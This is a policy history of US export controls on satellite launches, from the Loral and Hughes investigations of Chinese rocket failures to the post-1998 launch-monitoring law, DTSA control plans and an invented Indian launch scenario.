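The Americans and their colleagues were not convinced, and argued that a single break that never reconnected would be a simpler explanation and that the break might be somewhere else. They asked China to explain the flat reading and to run a simulation that accounted for all 22 seconds. They also criticised quality control, thought the tests for vibration and noise might be too mild, and recommended backups for parts whose failure alone could destroy the rocket.

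Loral's Nick Yen, the committee's secretary, faxed a draft report to China Great Wall on 7 May and the final version on 10 May. Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame around 20 May and finished by late June. In September, China announced that the fault was in the frame. Joints between gold and aluminium had deteriorated in an amplifier that drove the frame's motor.

The Pentagon concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the true cause. The timing supports this, but China's engineers had already listed that cause, an open circuit in the follow-up frame, among four possibilities in March and ruled it out by mid-April. The committee got them to reconsider it.

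In mid-May the trade newspaper *Space News* reported that Lim had already faxed the review to China. Officials acted within days. Robert Kovac, an analyst at DTSA, read the article and telephoned Loral to ask which licence covered the work. On 15 May Loral's export control manager assured him that the report had not gone to China, and apparently believed it. Five days later Yen admitted that it had. The State Department told Loral and Hughes to stop, and a third round of meetings planned for June never took place.

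### Why diagnosing a fault can teach more than the hardware

After both accidents, China had the wreckage of its own rocket, the drawings and the flight data, but its engineers lacked experience in judging which anomalies in the data mattered. Bucy's task force had thought that finished products rarely reveal how they were designed. But someone who helps diagnose a failure has to explain which possible causes to reject and which tests would rule them out.

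Such advice also saves a lot of testing. Suppose a team has ten possible causes and needs three weeks to test each one. If an outsider's remark moves the right one from last place to first, the team saves 27 weeks, even if the outsider supplies no data. Schweickert's rules allowed the committee to ask questions and reject conclusions, but asking why a sensor had stayed flat was enough to direct attention to the failed part.

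Loral's Long March 3B committee insisted that an explanation account for the entire flight and every reading. This method also applies to missiles, as William Graham told senators in 1998. An interagency team that reviewed the case that year was more concerned about China's exposure to Western diagnostic methods than about any fact about the guidance system. State Department officials had a similar concern about the Apstar 2 investigation, which they described as a tutorial for the Chinese. They thought Hughes had given more detailed help in that case than the Loral committee had.

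For the same reason, limiting engineers to public information offers little protection. Schweickert told the committee that its members could discuss anything in the public domain. State Department officials said this was wrong. Giving a foreigner an encyclopedia article needs no licence, but an experienced engineer who shares the same article during a technical discussion may be steering the listener towards an answer, which can be a defense service.

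### The settlements

The Justice Department ended its criminal investigation of Loral and Hughes around the beginning of 2002 without prosecuting either company. The State Department pursued civil penalties, as it had with Lockheed Martin over the kick motor for Asiasat 2. Boeing's 1998 settlement concerned Sea Launch and did not involve China.

| Company | Settlement | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
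| Boeing | 1998 | Sea Launch | $10 million |
| Lockheed Martin | June 2000 | Kick motor for Asiasat 2 | $13 million: $8 million over four years and $5 million for a computer system open to government officials |
| Loral | January 2002 | Intelsat 708 | $20 million: a $14 million fine and at least $6 million for export compliance |
| Hughes and Boeing | March 2003 | Apstar 2, Intelsat 708 and other satellite projects | $32 million: $20 million over seven years, $8 million for future compliance and $4 million credited for past spending |

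Lockheed Martin argued that it had a Commerce licence and had submitted its study of the motor to the Pentagon for editing. The Pentagon had blacked out all but five of about 50 pages. The State Department replied that the company had already sent out unedited copies, and that even the edited version gave China help it should not have had.

Hughes held out the longest. Boeing had bought its satellite business in 2000, and in December 2002 the State Department charged both companies with 123 violations. One charge was that Hughes had sought a licence for a Chinese interpreter without mentioning that his father was a general responsible for missiles and satellites. The department also complained that, unlike Loral, the two companies did not recognise how serious the violations were. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing's satellite division could face fines of up to $60 million and a ban on selling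 controlled technology abroad. In *Statement from Randy Brinkley, President of Boeing Satellite Systems*, Brinkley pointed out that the events predated the purchase and that Hughes had agreed to pay any penalties. Boeing nevertheless contributed $5 million of the $20 million in cash, according to Satellite Today's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003).

These sums were small relative to the business involved. The three settlements over China totalled $65 million, including $42 million in cash paid to the government, while the licence for Apstar 2 alone covered a $93 million transaction. The threat of being barred from exporting probably deterred companies more than the fines did.

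The settlements also provide little evidence of whether China's missiles improved. Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges. Hughes and Boeing expressed regret for not obtaining licences and acknowledged that such violations could harm national security, but did not concede that theirs had.

### The dispute over harm

Officials disagreed from the start about what China had gained. In June 1996 the CIA saw no proliferation concern in the Loral committee's report, though its analysts had reviewed only that document, and only for its relevance to ballistic missiles. That August the Pentagon found that there could be moderate harm. In March 1997 the State Department judged that the information could significantly improve the manufacture and reliability of the Long March 3B's guidance system. Two months later DTSA concluded that China's missiles were likely to benefit as well.

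Much of the argument was about whether China would use these parts in a missile. In their joint review of 1998, the agencies judged the Long March 3B guidance system an unlikely choice for future intercontinental missiles. The Cox Committee replied that the system was light and compact enough for the DF-31, a mobile missile then under development, but conceded that China would have to make it more rugged and would probably prefer a better system if it had one. None of the intercontinental missiles China had deployed used a fairing. The Pentagon thought Hughes's advice might help with a fairing for more advanced warheads, but had probably not altered the military balance.

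Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, took a middle position. The Congressional Research Service reports that he said in October 1998 that any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally", though they had helped solve a guidance problem in one of them faster. John Pike also objected that the Long March rockets were longer than the CSS-4 missile and had larger nose cones, so they underwent stresses that the missile did not. Like his point about fuel, this weakens the claim that advice on a particular part helped the missile program, but not the claim that lessons in method did.

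Loral maintained that China had identified a defective solder joint on its own and that the committee had merely agreed. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's report, which disputed where the break was, or with China's final finding, which placed it in a different frame. Loral also denied that the review led to any of China's later improvements. In April 1997 China listed 44 corrective actions that together covered all the committee's recommendations. A list from April 1996, before the review, had explicitly included only two of them. China may have come up with some of the others itself, since any serious investigation would have recommended better quality control.

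Hughes denied helping China's missiles and pointed out that Commerce had approved its report. The approval is relevant to the company's guilt, but not to what the Chinese learnt. Hughes had blamed the failure on the combination of the rocket's fairing and strong winter winds. China's government rejected this diagnosis, saying that two other Long March rockets had flown successfully with unreinforced fairings of the same type. Those flights do not refute the diagnosis, because it depends on the winds as well as the fairing.

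People often cited China's launch record after the accidents as evidence that the investigations had done harm. The Congressional Research Service counted 28 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to October 2003. The chance of such a run would have been about 5 per cent if each launch had a 10 per cent risk of failure, and about 24 per cent if the risk was 5 per cent. The run is therefore decent evidence that Chinese rockets had become fairly reliable, although a run counted from just after a failure always begins with a success.

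The run of successful launches is much weaker evidence that Americans were responsible. China reported the successes for all its launches together, and these used several kinds of rocket. The Long March 2E, on which Hughes had advised, flew successfully in November and December 1995, before the run began, and had not flown again by the time of the Pentagon's assessment in December 1998. The guidance system that Loral's committee examined served only the Long March 3A, 3B and 3C. China also had strong reasons of its own to improve quality control throughout the programme, since it could not sell launches that nobody would insure. A better test would compare rockets that benefited from American advice with those that did not, before and after 1996. Even that would measure only the reliability of space rockets, not whether Chinese engineers had used the same lessons on missiles.

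## 1998 to today: How a monitored exchange works, step by step

In October 1998, while the Justice Department was still investigating Loral and Hughes, the U.S. Congress made launch monitoring a legal duty in its annual defence authorisation act, *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*. Section 1513 returned all commercial satellites to the Munitions List, and so to State Department control, from March 1999. Section 1514 gave the President 45 days to put a list of requirements into effect, most of which addressed specific failures of the previous ten years.

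| What section 1514 requires | The weakness it answered |
|---|---|
| A technology transfer control plan approved by the Secretary of Defense, and an encryption plan approved by the director of the National Security Agency | Commerce had licensed eight campaigns without requiring a control plan |
| Pentagon monitors for all aspects of the launch, with the exporter paying the full cost | The Pentagon usually sent nobody if nobody would reimburse it |
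| A State Department licence, monitors and a separate control plan for any investigation of a failed launch | No monitors attended the Apstar 2 and Intelsat 708 investigations |
| Advance notice to the Pentagon of every meeting or other contact with the launch provider, and a certificate after the launch that the exporter gave it | Senators could not work out which meetings the monitors had attended |
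| Copies of licence applications for the Pentagon and the CIA, which also receive the approved licences | Departments often did not know what the others had licensed |
| Notice to Congress of each licence, and a yearly report on monitoring | Congress examined the unmonitored launches only years afterwards |
| A permanent staff that the Pentagon recruits and trains for this work | The Air Force lent monitors, who received three days' training |

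Monitoring under section 1514 starts long before the satellite reaches the launch site, with technical discussions about the design, development, operation and repair of satellites, rockets and launch facilities. It continues through transport, attachment to the rocket, testing, launch and the return of equipment to the United States, and also covers delays, cancellations and "all other aspects of the launch". The law includes related items such as fuel, test equipment, the adaptor and separate kick motors, the kind of hardware on which Martin Marietta had advised China.

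The clause on failures separately requires the control plan for an investigation to prevent the transfer of information that the foreign country could use to improve its missiles or space rockets.

Congress exempted launches in, or by nationals of, NATO members and major non-NATO allies, a legal status given to close partners such as Japan and Australia. The exemption depends on who launches the satellite, not on how sensitive the satellite is. Monitoring was therefore mandatory for launches on Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and Indian rockets, but not on French Ariane rockets. Section 1515 also required a President who wanted to permit a Chinese launch to tell Congress how many monitors it would need and what they would cost.

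### Guards, training and the power to stop a launch

The U.S. Congress returned to the subject a year later, after the Cox Committee had described sleeping guards and logs that perhaps nobody read. *Public Law 106-65, National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2000, Section 1404* covers security at the launch site. The satellite maker still pays for the guards, but they report directly to the government's monitor on anything concerning the control plan. They must have experience with satellite launches, training in the export rules and a background check as thorough as the one for a Secret clearance. There must be enough of them to protect the satellite around the clock.

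The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106-65, National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2000, Section 1409* set requirements for the monitors. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue regulations for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which then ran the monitoring. Monitors had to know the rules and have significant experience with satellites, rockets and launch operations. The Pentagon had to assign enough of them to provide coverage at all hours and, as far as possible, keep the same people on a campaign from the marketing stage through the launch and any failure analysis. It also had to improve its guidelines on what engineers could discuss and brief company staff on the rules at least once a year.

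Section 1409 also required the Secretary to authorise monitors to suspend a launch campaign at any time if necessary for national security. A suspension may only delay the launch by a few days, so a monitor can threaten it more credibly than DTSA could threaten a cancellation in the 1990s. The section provides no milder response, though, and suspension is still drastic for a minor lapse such as an open filing cabinet.

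Companies must pay the estimated cost of a year's monitoring before the fiscal year begins, and the two sides settle any difference from the actual cost at the end of the year. Monitors must file detailed reports, which the agency must archive. The annual report to Congress must list violations and the staff and money used for monitoring, and describe how well satellite makers cooperated. Congress also asked for a counterintelligence programme within the monitoring agency, because people who spend weeks at a foreign launch site are intelligence targets.

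### From statute to licence conditions

The State Department put these duties into its regulations at 22 CFR 124.15. An exporter must send drafts of the control plan and the encryption plan with its licence application, and name the officials who helped prepare the control plan. The application must also confirm that the exporter has arranged to reimburse the Pentagon, and name the official with whom it made the arrangement. An application without these papers is incomplete, so no department can leave the safeguards for another to add later.

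The regulation goes further than the statute in several places. Congress required notice of contacts with the launch provider, but the State Department requires notice of contacts with any foreign party to the export, including a foreign customer. The exporter has 30 days after the launch to certify that it gave this notice. A failure investigation includes analysis of the satellite as well as the rocket, and a launch counts as failed if the satellite lifts off but misses its proper orbit. The department may apply these controls to a launch by an ally if it sees a reason to.

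Another paragraph deals with insurers, whose demands had led to the Loral review in 1996. An exporter may no longer use any exemption to send technical data abroad to obtain insurance or satisfy an insurer, so each such transfer needs prior approval.

When most commercial satellites moved back to Commerce in 2014, the duties moved with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) introduced new paperwork for satellite launches. The bureau now requires an applicant to state that a Pentagon-approved control plan, an encryption plan and monitoring arrangements will be in place before a satellite is exported for launch outside the allied countries. For a launch by an ally, the applicant needs either the same arrangements or a Pentagon document stating that they are unnecessary. Help with fitting the satellite to the rocket, or with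 analysing a failed launch, still also needs State's approval.

### DTSA's three controls

The monitors now work in DTSA's Missiles, UAVs and Space Division. DTSA applies three "special export controls": the control plan, a review of technical data before export, and monitored meetings. The State Department can attach any of them to a licence as a proviso. A company handles all three through Spacelink, a secure website where it submits its licence, plans, documents and requests for monitors.

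DTSA's *Space Launch Technology* (2016) distinguished two forms of proviso on meetings. If DTSA "must monitor" a meeting, the company reimburses it. If DTSA has a "right to monitor", it decides whether to attend and, under its later guidelines, the company does not pay. A launch outside the allied countries normally falls under the first form because the law requires both monitoring and reimbursement.

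After State approves the licence, the company uploads it to Spacelink, then adds a draft control plan and later the final one. DTSA's page on the procedure, *Technology Transfer Control Plan (TTCP)*, states that the company may not export technical data or defense services until DTSA has approved the final plan. Section 1404 called for the Pentagon and the exporter to prepare this plan together, but in practice the company writes it and DTSA reviews it.

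DTSA's *Technology Transfer Control Plan Guidelines* (2021) describe what belongs in such a plan. Companies do not have to follow the suggested format, but DTSA wants plans to include many of its statements word for word, including one that the licence prevails if the plan conflicts with it. The plan reproduces the provisos and names every foreign party, its role and the countries where the exchange may take place. It also explains how the company will keep out foreigners the licence does not cover. An American who works for a foreign company counts as a foreign person.

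Every document for export gets its own number and a warning on each page, and the company logs who received it and when. DTSA then has up to ten business days to review it. Raw test results do not need this review, but reports that explain the test procedure or draw conclusions from the results do. DTSA can also waive review for documents that are repetitive or similar to ones it has already approved. It does not need to review an approved document again if the company has only translated it.

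The plan must cover visitors and devices as well as papers. It shows which parts of a building visitors may enter without an escort, what each type of badge permits, and which barriers hide other customers' satellites from view. DTSA's 2021 revision expanded the parts on personal phones, cameras, external drives and remote access to company networks. At the launch site, the company must state how often staff will check the security video and at what playback speed, because someone who plays it too fast may miss an intruder. Foreign photographers must stay within the maker's limits on distance and image resolution.

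The company appoints an "activity chair", usually an export control official, who opens each technical meeting by stating the licence number and that all provisos apply. Telephone calls, video calls and joint work on hardware all count as technical meetings. Everyone signs a roster with their name, nationality, company and the party they represent. The chair must have the complete licence and a list of the approved documents to hand, and must deal with anyone who arrives late. These rules apply whether or not a monitor is present. A monitor who does attend signs the minutes to approve them for release.

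| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Security and transport annexes to the control plan | 60 business days before hardware leaves |
| Request for monitors at launch activities | 40 business days before |
| Request for a monitor at a meeting abroad | 21 business days before |
| Request for a monitor at a meeting in the United States | 7 business days before |
| Request for a monitor on a telephone or video call | 5 business days before |
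| Detailed agenda, if the request had only a general one | 2 days before |
| DTSA's review of a document | Up to 10 business days |
| Minutes and roster uploaded to Spacelink | Within 5 business days afterwards |
| Certificate that the exporter notified the Pentagon of its contacts | Within 30 days after launch |

In 2015, DTSA's *TTCP Development Guidelines* had the same numbers for monitor requests but counted calendar days instead of business days. Companies now have to plan considerably further ahead, since 40 business days are eight weeks and 40 calendar days are less than six.

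### Launching from India

India is neither a NATO member nor a major non-NATO ally, so section 1514 applies to launches on its rockets. For many years the main obstacle was getting a licence at all. India and the United States signed a technology safeguards agreement on 20 July 2009, which opened Indian rockets to scientific and other non-commercial satellites with American parts. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which issues the licences, told exporters in *Licensing Satellite Components for Launch from India* (2009) that such launches might need monitoring under 124.15 and that it would still presume denial of licences for commercial satellites. According to IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, the agreement obliges India to accept American monitoring. *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Concerning the Agreement with India* records that the two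 governments extended the agreement in September 2015.

Commercial launches nevertheless took place. In February 2017 an Indian rocket carried 104 satellites, 96 of which belonged to two American operators. De Selding reported in *US policy on India's rockets* that American companies needed a waiver from existing policy for such a launch, and that this was not the first.

Commerce relaxed its policy in March 2023. Its deputy secretary, Don Graves, announced that officials would consider satellite exports to members of the Missile Technology Control Regime case by case instead of presuming denial. The regime is a group of countries that coordinate limits on missile exports, and India joined it in 2016. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Relaxes Export Review Policy for Certain Satellites, Parts* (2023) quotes Graves addressing companies that had been refused because of their choice of rocket.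 Bhandari (2023), in *What Does the United States' MTCR Policy Reform Mean for India's Space*, expected the change to bring more orders to India's space agency, ISRO, and to private Indian rocket companies.

ISRO's *LVM3-M6 / BlueBird Block-2 Mission* (2025) describes the December 2025 launch of a communications satellite for the American company AST SpaceMobile on ISRO's largest rocket. But two months later Indian companies were still asking for faster American licensing, according to The Indian Express' *US-India space forum meets in Bengaluru to draw momentum from 2025 TRUST* (2026). The 2023 change made a licence easier to get but did not remove the control plan or the monitors.

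### An invented launch, from sales talk to orbit

Suppose a company in Colorado is building a communications satellite that falls under Commerce's rules, and wants ISRO to launch it. The company, its conversations and the officials' decisions are invented, but the rules require the steps described.

**The first sales talk.** In January a sales team flies to Bengaluru. It can discuss the price, possible launch dates and the rocket's published lifting capacity. An Indian engineer asks how stiff the satellite's frame is, and the team replies that it needs a licence to discuss that. A company that wants technical discussions at this stage can apply for a technical assistance agreement that covers only marketing, then widen it later.

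**The licences.** Back in Colorado, the company applies to Commerce for permission to export the satellite, and to State for an agreement covering how it will be fitted to the rocket. It sends State its draft plans and the details of its payment arrangement with the Pentagon. State passes the application to DTSA, whose engineers recommend limits. The approval includes provisos that the company may supply form, fit and function data but may not help to design, test or improve the rocket, and that DTSA must monitor the technical meetings. The company loads everything into Spacelink and waits for DTSA to approve its final control plan.

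ISRO needs to calculate how the rocket and the satellite will shake each other in flight, the same kind of analysis Hughes's team had worked on in Beijing. The Americans write a report giving the satellite's mass, centre of gravity, natural frequencies and load limits. They add a chapter on how they built their computer model and why it has more points near the adaptor. They upload the report on a Monday. DTSA's review period starts on the next full business day, so it has until the Monday two weeks later to respond.

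DTSA returns the report and asks the company to remove the chapter. ISRO can do its calculation with the figures alone, and the chapter would show ISRO's engineers how to build better models for any rocket. The company deletes the chapter and uploads the report again, and DTSA approves the new version. The second review can take another ten business days, so the mistake may delay the project by two weeks.

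The company wants to meet ISRO's engineers in Bengaluru and requests a monitor 21 business days in advance. On the morning of the meeting, the activity chair states the licence number and passes around the roster. A man from an Indian parts supplier comes in late. His firm is not a party to the agreement, so the chair stops the discussion until he has left.

An ISRO engineer then asks how much sideways force the base of the satellite can bear. The figure is in the approved report, and the Americans give it.

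**The Americans must refuse a question.** The ISRO engineer replies that his own calculation puts the force above that limit about 50 seconds into the flight, and asks which part of his model the Americans would change. They think the model has too few points near the adaptor. But correcting it would improve India's ability to design rockets, which the licence forbids, so the chair declines to answer.

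The Americans also must not suggest the answer through a question. DTSA's guidelines tell companies to train staff not to ask leading questions, such as ones that begin "Have you considered". Staff may ask how ISRO intends to meet the requirement. Loral's review committee had pointed China towards the failed part largely by asking questions.

The guidelines contain no procedure for handling a question that the licence does not allow anyone to answer. The company could record the question in the minutes, which the monitor signs and the company uploads within five business days. DTSA would then have a record of what the other side wanted to know. If the company thinks the answer is necessary, it can ask State to amend the licence, but the monitor cannot give permission on the spot.

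In the meantime, the satellite's owner bears the risk. The company can strengthen the satellite, insist that ISRO show it can meet the limit, or choose another rocket. Without an amendment, it may not tell ISRO about the error, even if that would be the cheapest way to save the satellite.

**At the launch site.** Twelve weeks before shipment, the company submits its security and transport plans. American staff accompany the satellite and keep it in sight, even while Indian customs officers clear it. If they cannot keep it in sight, the company must explain in the plan how seals will protect it. Several other companies have satellites on the same rocket, so the company must also explain how its team will hold technical discussions when those companies' staff are in the room. Safety takes priority during fuelling, so the activity chair, who has attended the planning, may stay out of the danger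 area and follow the work by remote camera.

If the launch succeeds, the company has 30 days to certify that it notified the Pentagon of its contacts with the foreign parties.

**If the rocket fails.** Suppose the rocket's upper stage shuts down early and the satellite never reaches its orbit. The existing agreement does not cover an investigation. The American engineers can study their own data at home, but they must not discuss the cause with ISRO until State has approved their part in the inquiry. The Pentagon must set up a control plan for the investigation and send monitors to its sessions. If a London insurer wants a technical report before it pays, sending the report also requires approval.

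State allows the company to hand over the satellite's flight measurements and explain them. At the first session, an ISRO engineer shows a slide with four possible causes and asks which one the visitors find least convincing. The Americans must decline to answer, because ruling out even one cause would save ISRO some testing. Everything they present goes into Spacelink, including slides that the monitor approved on the spot. This gives the Pentagon a record from the start, which it didn't have after Apstar 2.

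### What the rules still leave to the company

The monitored exchange still depends on the company's honesty about which contacts are technical. Meetings on matters outside the ITAR need no notice, and the company makes the first judgement about whether the ITAR covers a meeting. DTSA assumes in its guidelines that all controlled meetings are technical, but acknowledges that industry does not always agree. The certificate after launch has the same weakness, because an official can readily check it against the meetings in Spacelink but not against an unreported telephone call.

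Informal talk remains the hardest part to monitor. Section 1514 requires notice of "all meetings and interactions" with the launch provider, which, read strictly, includes conversations over dinner. DTSA addresses this by requiring companies to teach their engineers not to discuss controlled data in hotel lobbies, taxis and restaurants. The government still relies on engineers to follow this training when no monitor is present.

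The rules are looser in programmes that DTSA has only a right to monitor. There, companies may hold informal discussions, daily meetings and weekly status meetings without notifying DTSA, as long as they discuss only data already approved and apply their own controls. Most meetings about parts smaller than a whole satellite or rocket are also exempt, unless they concern a major fault. Engineers who work together every day could hardly get anything done without these exemptions, but the exemptions mean that DTSA does not monitor the regular contact that the Bucy task force had ranked among the most effective ways to pass on know-how.

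Even where monitoring is compulsory, DTSA can waive it for a particular meeting. In 2015 it also warned companies that it could send a monitor only if staff were available. The 2021 guidelines omit that warning but keep the waiver. The written rules therefore don't show whether monitors attend nearly every meeting or DTSA waives monitoring for most of them.

A monitor's presence also does not guarantee that anyone will stop a careless answer in time. DTSA described the monitor in 2016 as an observer, and under the current guidelines monitors normally do not review new documents during a meeting. Section 1409 provides for monitors to suspend a launch campaign, which can prevent further disclosures but cannot undo one already made. The best protection is therefore an engineer trained not to give such an answer and a chair who knows the approved documents well enough to object.

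A host can also shut the monitor out, as the Chinese commander did in the Freja case. American law binds American companies and officials but not a foreign launch crew, so a monitor's access to an Indian rocket depends on what India has agreed to. If an ISRO officer closed the door to a guidance bay beneath the satellite, the monitor could now threaten to suspend the launch campaign, but still wouldn't know what had happened inside.

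## 1999–2026: What stricter monitoring achieved and what it cost

By the summer of 2000 the Pentagon had its own monitoring staff. It had filled about 33 of 42 authorised posts, competing with satellite companies for the same engineers. James Bodner, a senior Pentagon official, gave senators these figures that June (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls*, 2001). The rules then covered about 100 satellite and rocket programmes at 37 companies, and Bodner expected his staff to spend about 2,500 days on monitoring that fiscal year. Some programmes had a monitor at every technical meeting and at the launch site, while for others the Pentagon only reviewed the company's control plan. On Chinese and Russian projects, he said, monitors attended every meeting where technical data might change hands.

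In theory, this was enough. Over the following decade, the Pentagon monitored about ten launches a year. Keeping two monitors at a launch site for six weeks takes 84 person-days, so ten launches would use 840 and leave about 1,660 for meetings and factory work.

### No known leaks

The launch count comes from the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). It is often called the Section 1248 report, after the section of a defence authorisation act in which Congress ordered it. The report mainly concerned which satellites belonged on the Munitions List, but it also covered the special export controls on foreign launches. The Pentagon monitored more than 100 launches between October 1999 and December 2009. The departments knew of no unauthorised transfer of technology in any of them and concluded that monitoring worked.

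The departments were judging their own programme, and the word "known" limits their claim to what they knew about. David Tarbell could say much the same in 1998 about the three launches that nobody had monitored. The Pentagon did not see Hughes's reports on the Apstar 2 failure until three years after the company wrote them.

Suppose every launch has the same chance of a leak. If the Pentagon would detect every leak, finding none in 100 launches makes a leak rate above 3 per cent unlikely, since at that rate there would be only about a one in 20 chance of finding none. If it would detect only one leak in ten, the same record is compatible with a leak rate as high as 30 per cent. Having a monitor in the room makes detection more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

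Congress had asked for yearly reports on violations, staff and spending. The Section 1248 report gives only the total number of launches, with no count of meetings attended, documents returned or conversations stopped. Those counts would be better evidence of how well the monitors worked than the absence of known leaks. For example, if monitors interrupted 50 answers a year, they were catching mistakes that training had not prevented, while no interruptions would mean either that the engineers had become very disciplined or that the monitors were missing things.

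The departments were also partly wrong about the earlier failures. They wrote that the violations began in 1996 and that no monitors were present because the launches came under Commerce's rules. But Hughes's work on Apstar 2 was in 1995, and Intelsat 708 flew under a State Department licence with a monitor at the launch site. In both cases the violations came from an unlicensed investigation, and a company could still conceal one today. The 1998 law made the duty to apply for a licence explicit, and later settlements showed how much ignoring it could cost. Together, the law and the settlements may have deterred companies as much as the monitors did.

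### The end of launches in China

American satellites also stopped flying on Chinese rockets. Four went up after Congress passed the new law, two in December 1998 and two in June 1999, but Commerce had already approved their export. According to the Departments of Defense and State, no president had since granted the waiver needed for a Chinese launch of a satellite on the Munitions List. The departments' count of monitored launches begins in October 1999, so it includes none from China.

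This makes the clean record much weaker evidence that stricter monitoring worked. GAO had examined 20 Chinese launch campaigns from the 1990s and 23 Russian and Ukrainian ones, and all three transfers of sensitive technology it counted were to China. The Russian and Ukrainian launches had none confirmed even under the patchy monitoring of the 1990s, although Boeing's Sea Launch venture exported technical data without authorisation. Russia also had less to learn, since it had decades of experience with space rockets and intercontinental missiles. Ending the Chinese launches could have reduced the count from three to zero without any improvement in monitoring.

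William Reinsch, who still ran export controls at Commerce in 2000, came close to preferring this simpler remedy. He told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that after a crash the engineers want to find the fault and each side's insurer wants to blame the other side. He said some know-how will leak, so a government should decide at the outset whether it can accept that, and forbid the launches if it can't. Bodner answered that the monitors were there to prevent improper transfers, so the people in the room no longer all wanted the same thing. Their disagreement is hard to settle from the record after 1999, because the partner that worried Congress most was no longer taking part.

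### The satellite makers' losses

Satellite companies complained about the new rules. Clayton Mowry, director of the Satellite Industry Association (SIA), told the committee that American manufacturers had won 76 per cent of orders open to international competition in 1997 and 73 per cent in 1998. In the year after satellites returned to the Munitions List in March 1999, their share of announced orders was 52 per cent. Reinsch added that satellite exports had fallen by 40 per cent, from $1.06 billion in 1998 to $637 million in 1999.

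Few satellites were sold, and each was very expensive. Bodner put the past year's orders for satellites in high, fixed orbits at roughly two dozen. If the market share is based on about that many orders, the drop from 73 to 52 per cent represents about five satellites. At about $100 million each, the fall in exports represents roughly four satellites.

The export figures also came too soon to show how the new rules had affected sales. A satellite took one to three years to build, so most satellites shipped in 1999 must have been ordered before the change. Mowry himself mentioned a slump in Asia, technical faults that kept finished satellites on the ground, and rocket failures. He did not attribute the whole loss of market share to export controls, and said Hughes had never told him it had lost a sale because of licensing. John Holum, speaking for the State Department, said that only seven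 of the orders placed in 1999 had been open to competing bids.

The evidence of delay is better. Holum reported that satellite cases needing review by several departments had at first taken an average of 70 working days, and 50 in the most recent eight months. He was pleased, because the department's target was 90. But 50 working days are 70 calendar days, and Mowry said customers might give companies 30 or 60 days to bid. Canada's government had bought a satellite frame in Europe after waiting ten months for an American licence.

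Small suppliers suffered most. All satellite parts now needed a licence, including many that had not needed one under Commerce. Firms that had never employed anyone to deal with Washington called Mowry to ask how to get a licence. The State Department responded with a four-year licence for parts and technical data that covered repeated shipments to approved companies in allied countries. Members of Mowry's association thought it might remove about 70 per cent of their problems with applications.

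### How much of this came from the monitors

In a single 1998 act, Congress tightened launch monitoring and put all commercial satellites back on the Munitions List. The two measures imposed different burdens, though critics often treated them as one policy.

| Cost to the industry | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| Licences for parts and technical data, even to NATO countries | Munitions List |
| US approval before anyone resells a foreign satellite containing a listed American part | Munitions List |
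| Notice to Congress of sales above $50 million | Munitions List |
| Arms sanctions that also catch satellites, as those on Indonesia did in 1999 | Munitions List |
| Monitors' pay, administration and travel | Launch monitoring |
| Waiting for a monitor or for approval of a document | Launch monitoring |

Most of the industry's complaints come from the first four rows of the table. The Canadian sale failed while the company was waiting for a licence, so monitors cannot have been the cause. Over the previous decade, more than half of American-made commercial satellites for high, fixed orbits had flown on the European Ariane rocket, which Congress had exempted from compulsory monitoring. Mowry noted that his members paid for the monitors, but none of his five recommendations concerned monitoring. Reinsch wanted satellites returned to Commerce with a mandate for proper monitoring of launches.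 Bodner told senators that monitoring would stay in place whichever department issued the licences.

A rough calculation suggests that fees attracted little attention because they were small compared with the cost of delay. If each of Bodner's 2,500 monitoring days had cost an assumed $2,000, the bill for the whole industry would have been $5 million a year. Mowry said that the owner of a finished satellite could lose more than $10 million for every month it sat on the ground. Even at three times the assumed daily rate, a two-month delay to one satellite would cost more than a year of monitoring for the whole industry. Monitoring could therefore cost companies far more than the fees if they had to wait for it, for example if a late document review made a satellite miss its launch date.

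The Munitions List also encouraged European companies to stop using American parts. Reinsch gave the example of plastic film. DaimlerChrysler Aerospace needed Washington's permission to sell a satellite it was building in Germany if the satellite contained American film, but it needed no further British licence if it bought the film in Britain. The company had told several American suppliers that it had instructions to find European replacements. By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State were themselves warning that uncertainty over licences had encouraged other countries to develop "ITAR-free" satellites, which contain nothing subject to the State Department's arms rules.

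The departments' figures also suggest that the extra licensing achieved little among allies. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and another 4 per cent with them. It did not approve the remaining 0.3 per cent, about six applications, which lacked information. Some companies may have avoided submitting doubtful applications, and these figures would not include those cases.

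### The Section 1248 report and the 2014 reform

The Departments of Defense and State wanted to keep monitoring but apply it differently. They thought know-how about launches and failures posed the most serious risk, and they rated failure investigations the most dangerous. But the law required monitors based on where a satellite was launched and by whom, even when there was little to learn. In Russia, the Pentagon had to monitor a specially made table for holding the satellite even after the satellite was on the rocket. It also had to monitor the return of test equipment to the United States.

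The law did not require monitors when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket. It also did not cover launches from NATO territory that used Russian rockets and technicians, such as Soyuz launches from French Guiana. The Pentagon could choose to monitor such work, and did so for the Taurus II, an American rocket with Russian engines. But it had to pay for those monitors from its own budget, even though the risk was higher than in much of the work where companies paid for monitoring. The departments asked Congress to let the Pentagon decide where monitoring was necessary and charge the exporter whenever it monitored.

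They also recommended returning ordinary communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites and many parts to Commerce. In 1998 Congress had taken away the President's power to move satellites off the Munitions List, so it first had to restore that power. It did, and in May 2014 the Department of State (2014) published a narrower satellite category. According to SIA's *Export Control Reform*, tens of thousands of parts and ground terminals moved to Commerce's list along with the satellites. SIA welcomed the change, though it still objects to controls on items such as electric propulsion and the technology that separates a satellite from its rocket.

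The reform kept launch monitoring, which is close to what Reinsch had proposed in 2000. This outcome also fits the evidence on costs, since the government removed much of the licensing burden but kept monitoring the riskier meetings. DTSA's guidelines now allow it to waive monitoring of a particular meeting, which the departments said in 2012 they could not do.

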